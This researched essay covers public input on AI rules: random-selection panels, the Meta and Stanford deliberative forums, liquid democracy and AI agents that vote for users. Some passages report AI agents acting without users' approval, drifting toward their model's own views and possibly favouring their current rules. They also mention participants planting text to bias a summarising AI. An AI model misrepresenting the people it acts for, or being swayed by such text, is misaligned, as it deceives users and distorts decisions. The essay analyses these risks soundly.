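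Being on a panel instead of voting in a mass vote makes a much bigger difference to someone who cares about other people. If she has no idea where support on the panel lies between 40% and 60%, her chance of changing the result is about 1 in 200. If she also cares slightly about the 100 million other users the rule would affect, as in the earlier example, reading about the rule is worth about $2,500 to her, up from $3.70 in the mass vote. If there is only a one in ten chance that the company will follow the panel, the reading is still worth about $250.

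A survey respondent would have the same influence if the company followed the majority of 1,000 respondents, but would usually answer within minutes and without being given anything to read. An assembly sets aside time for learning, and its members have a good reason to read the briefing first because they have agreed to discuss the subject with strangers.

Some evidence suggests that people do learn. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a weekend of online discussions about chatbots in four countries. Agreement with the true statement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, but by only 3.9 in Germany and 2.9 in Brazil. After a later forum in five other countries, participants used AI tools more. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*,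 from CDDRL, a Stanford research center on democracy, takes this as evidence that they wanted to learn more. This is weaker evidence, because a weekend spent discussing chatbots can also promote their use.

### From invitation to panel

Filling an assembly by lot takes several steps:

1. The organizers decide how many members they want and set quotas. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.
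2. They invite thousands of people at random. de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, note that French organizers dial phone numbers at random, while German ones draw names from municipal population registers.
3. People who are willing to serve join a pool of volunteers. Typically only 2–5% of those invited accept, according to Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*.
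4. The organizers draw the panel from the pool by a lottery that respects the quotas.
5. The members meet, usually for some payment, and the organizers replace those who drop out if they can.

Self-selection returns at the third step, when people decide whether to accept the invitation. Suppose the organizers send 10,000 invitations to fill 100 seats. In the population, 40% are university graduates, and graduates are three times as likely as others to accept.

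| | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Acceptance rate | 6% | 2% |
| Volunteers in the pool | 240 | 120 |
| Seats under the quota | 40 | 60 |
| A volunteer's chance of a seat | 17% | 50% |
| An invited person's chance of a seat | 1% | 1% |

Without a quota, the lottery would fill about 67 of the 100 seats with graduates. The quota corrects this by giving volunteers without degrees three times the chance of a seat that graduate volunteers have. Everyone who received an invitation then has the same overall chance, although the quota seems unfair to the graduates in the pool.

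Payment should narrow the gap in acceptance rates by covering lost wages or childcare costs, but it won't do much to persuade people who hate speaking in front of strangers.

Dropout can make a carefully drawn sample unrepresentative. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a national deliberative poll that began with a survey of 1,068 people. Of the 570 in the treatment and control groups, only 271 completed the final survey. If bored or outnumbered participants are more likely to leave, a panel that started out balanced will end up skewed. Organizers can prepare for dropout by choosing alternates in advance, and *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examines how to pick them.

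### Making the lottery fair

The draw is easy with one quota, as in the table. Real panels have quotas for four to eight characteristics, such as age, sex, education and region, and it can be hard to find any group of volunteers that satisfies them all. Older software added people one at a time, avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. It usually found a valid panel, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of being chosen.

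In their 2021 study, Flanigan and colleagues ran a widely used program of this type, which they call LEGACY, 10,000 times on each of the ten pools. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%, but LEGACY gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03%. In nine of the ten pools, LEGACY almost never chose some of the volunteers.

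The people it left out tended to have several characteristics that were common in the pool. The least favored volunteers typically had less than a hundredth of the average chance of being selected. This gap is too large to justify on the grounds that such people are more likely to volunteer, as with the graduates above. They would have to be 100 times as likely as the average person to accept an invitation, which is impossible when the average is 2–5%.

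Flanigan and colleagues' replacement, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and finds the fairest lottery among them. It then adds the panel that would most improve fairness, and repeats this until no addition helps. In the largest pool, it gave every volunteer at least a 2.6% chance. The Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit, had used it for more than 40 panels by June 2021.

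The method can also make the draw easy to check. For a panel in Michigan, the organizers converted LEXIMIN's result into 1,000 numbered panels and used lottery machines to draw one. Volunteers could see how many of the 1,000 panels they were on.

One weakness of LEXIMIN is that its final lottery contains only a few different panels, so two volunteers might always be chosen together, or never. De Azevedo and Gölz instead give every valid panel the same chance. Redrawing names at random until a panel meets the quotas would achieve this but take far too long, so they found a shortcut, which worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems. When they removed one set of quotas, such as those for age, their panels were more likely than LEXIMIN's type of panel to meet those quotas anyway. This is encouraging for groups that organizers forget to protect, though the method gives some volunteers a lower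 chance of selection than LEXIMIN does.

### What quotas can't correct

Quotas correct imbalances only in the characteristics that organizers ask about. In the example above, suppose half of the graduates and half of the non-graduates are enthusiastic about AI, and enthusiasts are twice as likely to accept. The panel will still have 40 graduates, but about 67 of its 100 members will be enthusiasts.

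The organizers could add a quota for attitudes to AI. To set it, they would need to know what share of the population is enthusiastic about AI, probably from a survey that enthusiasts are also more likely to answer. And a panel that meets each quota separately can still have the wrong combinations of people, such as enough women and enough young people but hardly any young women.

Flanigan and colleagues (2020) proposed estimating how likely each volunteer was to accept an invitation, then giving those who were less likely a better chance in the final draw. They estimated these probabilities by comparing a real pool of volunteers with a public survey of the general population. This method handles combinations of characteristics better than quotas alone, but it can correct only for characteristics that both the organizers and the survey recorded. It also assumes that everyone has some chance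 of accepting, but some people would refuse any invitation.

Even if self-selection comes back, a lottery's main advantage is that campaigns can't flood it. Suppose a campaign has 100,000 committed supporters on a platform with a billion users. They could cast 15% of the votes in an open ballot the size of Facebook's last one. If the company instead invited 30,000 users at random, only about three of those supporters would receive an invitation. The rest of the panel would be people who hadn't sought out the issue.

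### The AI forums run by Meta and Stanford

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several deliberative polls on AI, most of them with Meta. Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's 2025 study collected votes or rankings, but participants in the deliberative polls also discussed the proposals and questioned experts. An earlier Meta forum, on bullying in virtual worlds, had more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*.

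| Forum | Countries | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | 1,108 |
| AI agents, 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | About 900 | About 1,000 |
| AI policies, October 2025 | United States, with a separate group in Colorado | 202 and 52 | 273 and 67 |
| AI agents (industry-wide), November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | Not given in the announcements |
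| AI wearables, 2026 | India, United States | About 250 and 319 | Yes, in the United States |

The fullest account of recruitment comes from Chang and colleagues, who describe how participants were found for the 2023 chatbot forum. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels, which people join voluntarily. A third of them (5,476) said they were interested in the forum. The organizers invited 3,974 of these and kept the other 1,502 as a control group, who only answered surveys. Of those invited, 39% took part in the forum, which lasted a weekend, while 74% of the control group completed both surveys.

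Participants met by video in small groups. Software managed the speaking queue, prompted people who hadn't spoken and intervened when someone was rude. Between group sessions, experts answered the groups' questions. Before and after the discussions, participants rated 38 proposals on subjects such as whether chatbots should seem human or use past conversations to personalize their answers.

The forum almost certainly had too many chatbot users, although Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative" and say the results apply to each country's general population. Among the American participants, 59.5% had already used ChatGPT or something similar. Collective Constitutional AI, which recruited Americans in the same year, relied on a survey in which only 58% had heard of ChatGPT. The forum's participants do look fairly typical in age and sex, and YouGov weighted them by age,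 sex and education.

This probably affected the results. American users were 20 to 30 points more favorable than non-users to letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. If users made up 60% of the forum but only 30% of the public, a 25-point gap would make the forum's results overstate public support by 7.5 points. Discussion generally narrowed the gap slightly, so the overstatement would be a little smaller afterwards.

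The control group can't reveal this problem, because its members had also joined YouGov's panel and said they were interested. It can show whether the forum itself changed opinions, provided the two groups started out alike. They did in Brazil, Spain and the United States, where their initial ratings differed significantly on one to three proposals, and chance alone would produce about two. In Germany they differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals compared, although never by much more than one point on a 0-to-10 scale.

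Participants became more positive about AI in all four countries:

| Share who thought AI had a positive impact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

These are changes among participants only. For the proposals, Chang and colleagues also subtracted the control group's change, which gives a better measure because it removes the effect of news between the two surveys.

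The 2024 forum covered more of the world. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes its participants as representative samples of five countries' populations. But the participants deliberated in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, which would exclude Nigerians and South Africans who don't speak English well.

In November 2025, six companies (Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft) took part in a forum on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if users had to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*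 (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

These answers are useful to a designer, but neither announcement gives a response rate. If the 503 participants were split about evenly between the two countries, the margin of error for each country would be about six points even with perfect random sampling. Meta's article also doesn't name anything the company changed as a result.

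Participants in the October 2025 deliberation discussed law rather than product design. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the proposals came from a Colorado act on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, healthcare and housing. The Colorado sample had only 52 participants and 67 controls, so a gap of up to 18 points between them could easily arise by chance. For the national groups of 202 and 273, the figure is about nine points. Tracking changes in the same people is more precise than comparing the groups once, but even then only a large shift in Colorado would be convincing.

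The wearables forum had 319 American participants (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026), which *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* rounds to 300. Participants in both the United States and India strongly supported letting users control when devices such as smart glasses record their surroundings. Americans preferred to leave the use of wearables in public to individuals, while Indians slightly preferred that governments set the rules. An open worldwide vote would have hidden this difference unless the organizer had reported results by country.

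### Do people who aren't drawn have a say?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argued in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that handing decisions to a randomly chosen assembly requires everyone else to defer blindly to it. Other citizens didn't choose the members and can't vote them out. They also can't assume the members share their views, because the members have changed their minds in discussions nobody else heard.

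Hélène Landemore, who proposed the global consultation on AI, defends selection by lot on the grounds that everyone has an equal chance of serving and that members rotate, so people take turns governing. Taking turns works reasonably well in a town of 100,000 people, where filling two panels of 100 every year would create 10,000 seats in 50 years, enough for a tenth of the residents. It works badly for a global platform, because a company with a billion users that convened 1,000 of them every month for 50 years would reach 0.06% of them.

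A better argument from equality is that a lottery gives each user as much influence in advance as an election with 100% turnout, which no platform will ever achieve. Before the draw, a user's chance of deciding the result is the chance of being chosen multiplied by a panel member's chance of casting the deciding vote. With a billion users and a panel of 1,000, that is one in a million times 1 in 200, or 1 in 200 million. On the same assumptions, each user would have the same chance if all billion voted. But unlike an open ballot, a lottery prevents users who care deeply about a rule from voting on it unless they are chosen. This affects the people with the most at stake as well as campaigners.

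James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, responds to Lafont's point about members changing their minds by saying that a deliberative poll shows what the whole public would think if it could consider the arguments and get its questions answered. On this view, members should come to differ from the public. But the result is then a prediction, and it is hard to tell someone who disagrees with it that she has in effect consented.

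Lafont's objection is more serious when the assembly has more power. According to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, some theorists want assemblies to replace legislatures, but the vast majority of assemblies have contributed to ordinary policymaking. If a company asks 1,000 people for advice but makes the final decision itself, users still defer to the company. The objection would apply much more strongly if the panel's decision were binding.

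Ireland combined the two approaches. Its assemblies considered same-sex marriage and abortion, and the whole electorate then voted on both in referendums. An AI company could likewise put a panel's recommendation to a vote of all its users, but turnout would probably be tiny, as in other platform votes. It could instead show the panel's reasons to a fresh random sample and then survey them. If most respondents rejected the recommendation, the company would know that the panel's views had moved away from the public's and that its reasons had not persuaded the public.

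### Who writes the questions and the briefing?

Assembly members can reach a thoughtful conclusion about the wrong question. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* says the forum would gather feedback on questions the AI industry was considering as it developed agents. Companies are more likely to ask how an agent should request approval than whether they should release it.

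Stanford has safeguards against biased material. Academics and non-profits, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the industry forum's briefing for balance and accuracy. An advisory committee did the same for the 2023 forum, where participants also wrote questions for the experts.

Participants became more positive about AI at an event run with an AI company, which is still a concern. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or the briefing may have favored the company. A control group can show that the forum caused the change, but it can't distinguish between these explanations. An organizer could test for bias by giving half the groups a briefing written by the company's critics. If both halves became more positive, a biased briefing would be a much less likely explanation. Letting members add proposals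 would reduce the organizers' control over the agenda, but it would leave less time to discuss the existing ones.

The questions in an ordinary survey can also be loaded, but respondents don't spend a weekend with the organizer's material. Their answers are therefore less likely to be skewed by a biased briefing, but also less informed.

### The missing list of AI users

To draw a random sample, an organizer needs a list of the population, or a substitute such as random phone numbers. No list exists of everyone who uses AI, let alone everyone it affects. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, an average of 16 per country. It acknowledges that the survey wasn't nationally representative and that participants needed reliable internet access.

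Online panels like YouGov's are a compromise. Their members are volunteers, so the usual margin of error doesn't strictly apply, and Meng's *ρ* may not be zero. But organizers can compare the people who accept with those who decline. For the 2023 forum, YouGov interviewed more than 10,000 people who weren't interested in taking part. Publishing their opinions next to the participants' would show how far the forum differed from YouGov's panel much better than the control group does.

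An AI company can sample from its own accounts, a list that polling companies lack. It could invite random users inside the app, record how many saw the invitation and send reminders. However, some people have several accounts, and heavy users would be more likely to see the message. The list also leaves out people who don't use the product but are affected by it, such as a teacher whose students use it. To include them, the company would need national samples, which it could weight by population to approximate the world. That would be slow and imperfect, but it would cover many people whom an open vote inside the app would miss.

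### Cost

Paying 1,000 people $15 an hour for a 16-hour weekend would cost $240,000, before experts, translation and staff. That is $240 per person, compared with about €5 per voter in Madrid's 2017 vote, though the vote's total cost of €1.1 million was much higher. A large AI company could easily afford a panel for its most important rules, but not for every minor revision. An ordinary survey would be cheaper for minor revisions, provided people could answer without much reading.

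Software reduces the cost of moderation. The 2023 forum had 166 small groups, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, and human moderators for all of them would have been expensive. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an AI-assisted moderator can have some of the same effects as face-to-face deliberation. If it can, many more people could take part.

The largest version of this idea is "Deliberation Day", Ackerman and Fishkin's 2004 proposal that the whole country meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. This would answer Lafont's objection, because nobody would have to defer to a panel. But paying a billion chatbot users $15 an hour for an eight-hour day would cost $120 billion, and without payment most would probably ignore the invitation.

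## Voting through delegates and AI representatives

An organizer could let members hand their votes to other members, as token holders do in DAOs, instead of drawing a few people by lot. More recent proposals would let an AI system speak for each person. Both methods could represent far more people in a decision, but it is less clear that they would increase participation.

### Liquid democracy

In liquid democracy, members can vote or pass their vote to any other member, who can also pass it on. Members who pass on their vote can take it back at any time.

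Suppose the ten members of a forum are deciding whether to ban AI-generated images. Anna, Ben and Carla vote, and the other seven delegate. Three members give their votes to Ben and two give theirs to Anna. Dev gives his to Emma, who passes it to Anna along with her own. Anna now has five votes, Ben has four and Carla has one. All ten votes count, even though only 30% of the members voted directly.

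Kling, Kunegis and colleagues show in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) that the number of votes a delegate holds can be a misleading measure of power. Suppose three delegates, Anna, Ben and Carla, hold five votes, four votes and one vote, and a majority takes six. Anna needs the support of either Ben or Carla, and they can't pass anything without her. Ben therefore has no more power than Carla, despite having four times as many votes. If one of his supporters switches to Anna, she can decide everything alone.

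### The Pirate Party's super-voters

Germany's Pirate Party ran the world's largest liquid democracy on software called LiquidFeedback. Members proposed policies and voted on them to establish the party's opinion. They could delegate their votes on all issues, on one subject or on a single issue.

Kling and colleagues analyzed the platform's records from August 2010 to November 2013, which cover 13,836 users, 499,009 votes, 6,517 proposals and 14,964 delegations. Proposals received an average of about 77 votes, equivalent to 0.6% of users. Actual turnout was probably higher, because many users joined late and some proposals may never have reached a vote. About a quarter of users voted more than ten times. The 54 busiest each voted more than 1,000 times and together cast at least 11% of all votes.

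Delegation seems to have appealed mainly to people who were already active. The median voter voted 8 times, compared with 42 times for people who had delegated at least once and 64 for people who had received a delegation. This is partly because people who stayed longer had more chances to vote and to give or receive delegations. Still, we would not expect this pattern if delegation mostly gave a voice to members who had no time to vote.

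Most voters received no delegations, while 38 people had more than 100 at some point. Delegations became more concentrated over time, and party members argued about whether these "super-voters" made the platform undemocratic. Many users became inactive.

Kling and colleagues found that the super-voters used their power sparingly. Removing all delegated votes left 84.9% of the results unchanged. On average, delegates who could have decided a vote alone reversed the result only about a third of the time. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) argues that this restraint doesn't remove the case for spreading power more evenly. Kling and colleagues also saw no reason to assume that it would last.

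Delegates may also have affected which proposals the party passed. Members became more critical with experience, and their approval rate fell from about 80% on their first vote to below 50%. When Kling and colleagues included the votes that delegates cast on members' behalf, the rate settled at about 70%. Proposals typically needed a two-thirds majority, so the researchers credit delegates with preventing stagnation. But delegates could also have passed proposals that the more experienced members would have rejected.

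A delegated vote is also weak evidence of what the person who delegated it would have wanted. Before delegating, people agreed with their future delegate on 61% of the proposals they both voted on, while two random members agreed on 51%.

### How an AI representative works

An AI representative is a software agent that argues for one person's views, so nobody has to find a like-minded member to delegate to, and no member collects hundreds of votes. César Hidalgo proposed a version of this in 2018, called "augmented democracy". Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, explains that elections make people choose between parties that each offer a bundle of policies, whereas personal agents could help them decide on each policy separately without having to study them all.

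For a rule on what a chatbot may say about medication, the process might look like this:

1. **Interview.** The agent asks a nurse for her views. She says that chatbots should discuss doses but should ask about allergies first.
2. **Discussion.** Her agent argues for this in a group chat with other people's agents.
3. **Draft.** Another AI system writes a rule and revises it as the discussion continues.
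4. **Approval.** The nurse reads the result and accepts it, or corrects what her agent said.

The last step is the only one that shows whether the agent got her views right. It is also the easiest to skip.

### How accurately can models predict a person's choices?

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used data from a website where 267 Brazilian volunteers chose between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programs of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with details such as their age, education and political leaning. They then had the models predict the other half's choices from those details alone.

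The best model was right 77% of the time and the next three about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually did better than simply assuming that left-wing people prefer Lula's policies and conservatives prefer Bolsonaro's. But their answers sometimes depended on which policy came first in the question. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that such models weren't ready for use in a real democratic system.

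All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. These gaps persisted when the researchers trained the models on equal numbers from each group. Unequal accuracy can skew a vote even if everyone has an agent, and adding more users doesn't reduce the error. Suppose half of a platform's users support a rule, and agents vote correctly for a share *a* of supporters and *b* of opponents. The share of votes in favor is then (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2. If the agents are right for 80% of supporters and 70% of opponents, the rule gets 55% of the vote, the same result as if supporters were 1.2 times as likely to vote as opponents.

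Newer models that interview each person should do better. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes agents that vote on behalf of small investors. It cites evidence that models predict individuals' survey answers more accurately, and with less bias, when they have more personal information. But someone who gives short answers in the interview would get a less accurate agent than someone who talks for an hour.

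Predictions may be more useful for improving surveys than for replacing votes. In the Brazilian data, the choices of a random 5% of volunteers (about 13 people) explained roughly 30% of the variation in the policies' popularity among all 267 volunteers. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. The benefit was smaller with larger samples, and the estimates were of the volunteers' opinions, not those of Brazilians in general.

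### What people thought of having an agent

In the largest experiment on AI representatives, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 Americans help divide an imaginary budget between four priorities. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, used six AI topics, including privacy, deepfakes and education. Each participant went through three processes in random order, with a different topic each time:

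- In a direct discussion, the participant joined a group chat with four AI agents playing members of the public and other representatives. Another AI system, the "Policy Writer", drafted the budget.
- With an AI representative, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in a similar chat.
- With a single AI, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant, read four simulated interviews and wrote the budget alone.

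Participants preferred taking part themselves, rating it 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for the AI representative and 6.1 for the single AI.

Anthis and colleagues report that the representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure depends on the measure, and the table shows the percentage for each one, calculated from the effects they report.

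| Measure | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 68% |
| Comparison of all three processes at the end | 58% |
| Ratings during each process | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 82% |

The fairness result is stronger, because the remaining difference between the representatives and direct discussion was small enough to be chance.

Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, and their answers about its accuracy explained almost none of the remaining gap in satisfaction. Perhaps people like taking part, which is the *D* term in the calculus of voting. An agent makes participating easier, but it may also take away the main reason many people vote.

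The "direct" discussion included only one human. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a discussion with other people instead, participants split evenly between preferring that and preferring an AI representative. An AI representative may be a more attractive alternative to a real meeting than these scores suggest, or participants may have imagined an unpleasant meeting.

### Some agents have more influence than others

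Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people. They randomly varied how the agents behaved, then measured how similar the final budget was to the one each simulated person wanted. For example, if a person wanted to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chose 30/30/20/20, a tenth of the budget was allocated differently than that person wanted, and the similarity was 90 points.

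Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their person's preferences as numbers. Agents that spoke later in each round also did better. Exaggerating a preference worked no better than stating it accurately, and agents did equally well arguing from logic or from personal stories. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least, with three other models in between.

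The researchers repeated the experiment with five of Google's Gemini models. The table gives the estimated effects from the Gemini version, scaled to the full range of each setting.

| Change | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Least cooperative setting instead of most | 3.1 points |
| Stating preferred percentages | 2.5 points |
| Speaking last of five instead of first | 1.8 points |
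| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 points |

These effects are large compared with the benefit of having an agent at all. On average, the final budget of a simulated person's own group was only 6.2 points closer to what that person wanted than other groups' budgets were. If the effects are additive, switching from a brief, agreeable agent to a long-winded, stubborn one gains a person slightly more than that.

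A company that makes money from a chatbot could test thousands of instructions to find the most persuasive ones, while an ordinary user would probably keep the default. Four in five participants in the human experiment were at least moderately worried about manipulation. People can also attack the system directly. Gudiño-Rosero simulates participants who submit text designed to make the AI that summarizes a discussion favor their side, and finds that the attacks' success depends on the balance of opinion and the rhetoric used.

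An organizer could easily fix some of this by giving everyone the same model, limiting the length of messages and randomizing the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed number of messages, such as ten, to use at any point. Stubbornness is harder to regulate, since some people have strong views and want an agent that defends them. One participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled".

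### What happened on a public platform

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where anyone can create an agent. The agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file, the "memory". It checks for new discussions on a schedule the user chooses and joins those it has enough information about, without asking the user. In each discussion it writes an opinion, can propose a statement for the group to agree on, and ranks all the proposed statements. A voting rule called the Schulze method picks a winner from the rankings.

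Agents on the site act without their users' prior approval. Users can afterwards edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them an action that may have misrepresented them.

When Low and colleagues wrote their paper, the site had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Of the 91 users whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The rest may have checked their agent's work and found it acceptable, but some opinions did need correcting. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Another couldn't understand what their agent had written. Correcting one opinion doesn't change the agent's earlier ones, so a user whose agent has written many opinions has to find and fix each one.

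The opinions that agents wrote from memory were also suspiciously alike. On a standard measure of text similarity, where identical texts score 1, pairs of opinions in the same discussion averaged 0.75, compared with 0.65 when agents had first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions.

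The models' own views may be replacing the users'. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents assigned political positions drifted towards their model's leanings during a debate. The Habermolt figures are weaker evidence, because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who complete one may already have more unusual views.

Drift would be especially awkward in a debate about AI behavior norms. If Claude represented users in a discussion of Claude's constitution, Anthropic would already have trained it on the existing version. The agents might favor the current rules even when their users didn't, and Anthropic would see what looked like public approval.

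Agents may also agree too easily. In a separate test by Anthis and colleagues, groups of agents wrote rules for swarms of AI agents in 1,000 discussions, and every group finished at the earliest permitted point. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but also in another group's policy 69% of the time. Low and colleagues found a related problem when they used AI models to judge different ways of writing a group statement. The statements that best represented agents' views tended to be vague, which would make them of little use to a company, and those specific enough to act on tended to lose support.

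### Does this solve low turnout?

With AI representatives, each additional vote would take a person much less effort. But a person still has to set up an agent, and the calculus of voting applies to that decision too.

The user from the earlier examples values her time at $15 an hour, so a ten-minute interview would cost her $2.50 worth of time. Suppose her agent then picks the right side three times out of four. If she cares only about her own $20 stake in a rule and can't predict the result, each vote by the agent is worth about 0.004 cents to her, and it would have to vote about 67,000 times to repay the interview. If she also cares about 100 million other users, each vote is worth about $3.75, and the first one covers the cost.

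So an agent helps people who already care about the result but don't have time to study every proposal. It doesn't give a self-interested person a reason to sign up. Checking the agent's votes also still takes time. If a user spends two minutes on each of 50 votes a year, that takes $25 worth of her time, ten times as much as the interview. She might reasonably skip the checking, and then she would be rationally ignorant about her agent's instructions instead of the proposals.

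The experiment doesn't show how many people would sign up, because the researchers recruited its 746 participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Habermolt's users volunteered, but a small research project with 159 agents is a poor guide to how many a large company could attract. Anthropic's interviews with Claude users are probably a better guide, since people would also set up an agent through an interview. At the estimated response rate for those interviews, a platform with a billion users would get between 800,000 and 4 million agents.

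The best argument for those agents is that they could vote on everything, including the dull questions that most people skip. They are more likely to keep turnout from falling over successive votes than to make it high in the first one. But the same self-selected group would decide every question, and it would probably contain too many AI enthusiasts. In the experiment, people who used AI more and had a more positive view of it were more satisfied with all three processes.

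A company could avoid the sign-up problem by giving everyone an agent and inferring their views from past conversations. Turnout would then be 100% by definition, even if no user knew a vote had taken place. Low and colleagues warn that agents could distort decisions while creating the appearance of broad participation. To guard against this, an organizer could publish how many people set up an agent, how many were interviewed on the topic and how many checked the result.

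Proponents can fairly reply that the alternative is rarely a well-informed vote by everyone. Many people may prefer an imperfect agent to no voice at all. Anthis and colleagues add that agents could discuss technical subjects that would take people a long time to learn, or confidential information that a company can't show the public. They present agents as a way to amplify human participation, not replace it. But confidential discussions would make the checking problem worse, since users couldn't read the arguments presented to their agents.

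Low and colleagues also think checking could become easier. The site could ask for corrections while users are already on it, and alert them when an agent is especially likely to have misrepresented them. It could also organize each agent's memory so that one correction fixes every opinion that relied on the mistake. These ideas are sensible, but nobody has yet shown that they would get many more people to check.

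Agents would probably work better combined with random selection. A company could choose 1,000 users at random and pay each of them $2.50 for a ten-minute interview. For $2,500, about 1% of the cost of paying the same people for a weekend of discussion, it would have a panel of agents to consult on minor revisions throughout the year. It could also ask 100 of the users some of the same questions directly, to see how often their agents had answered correctly.
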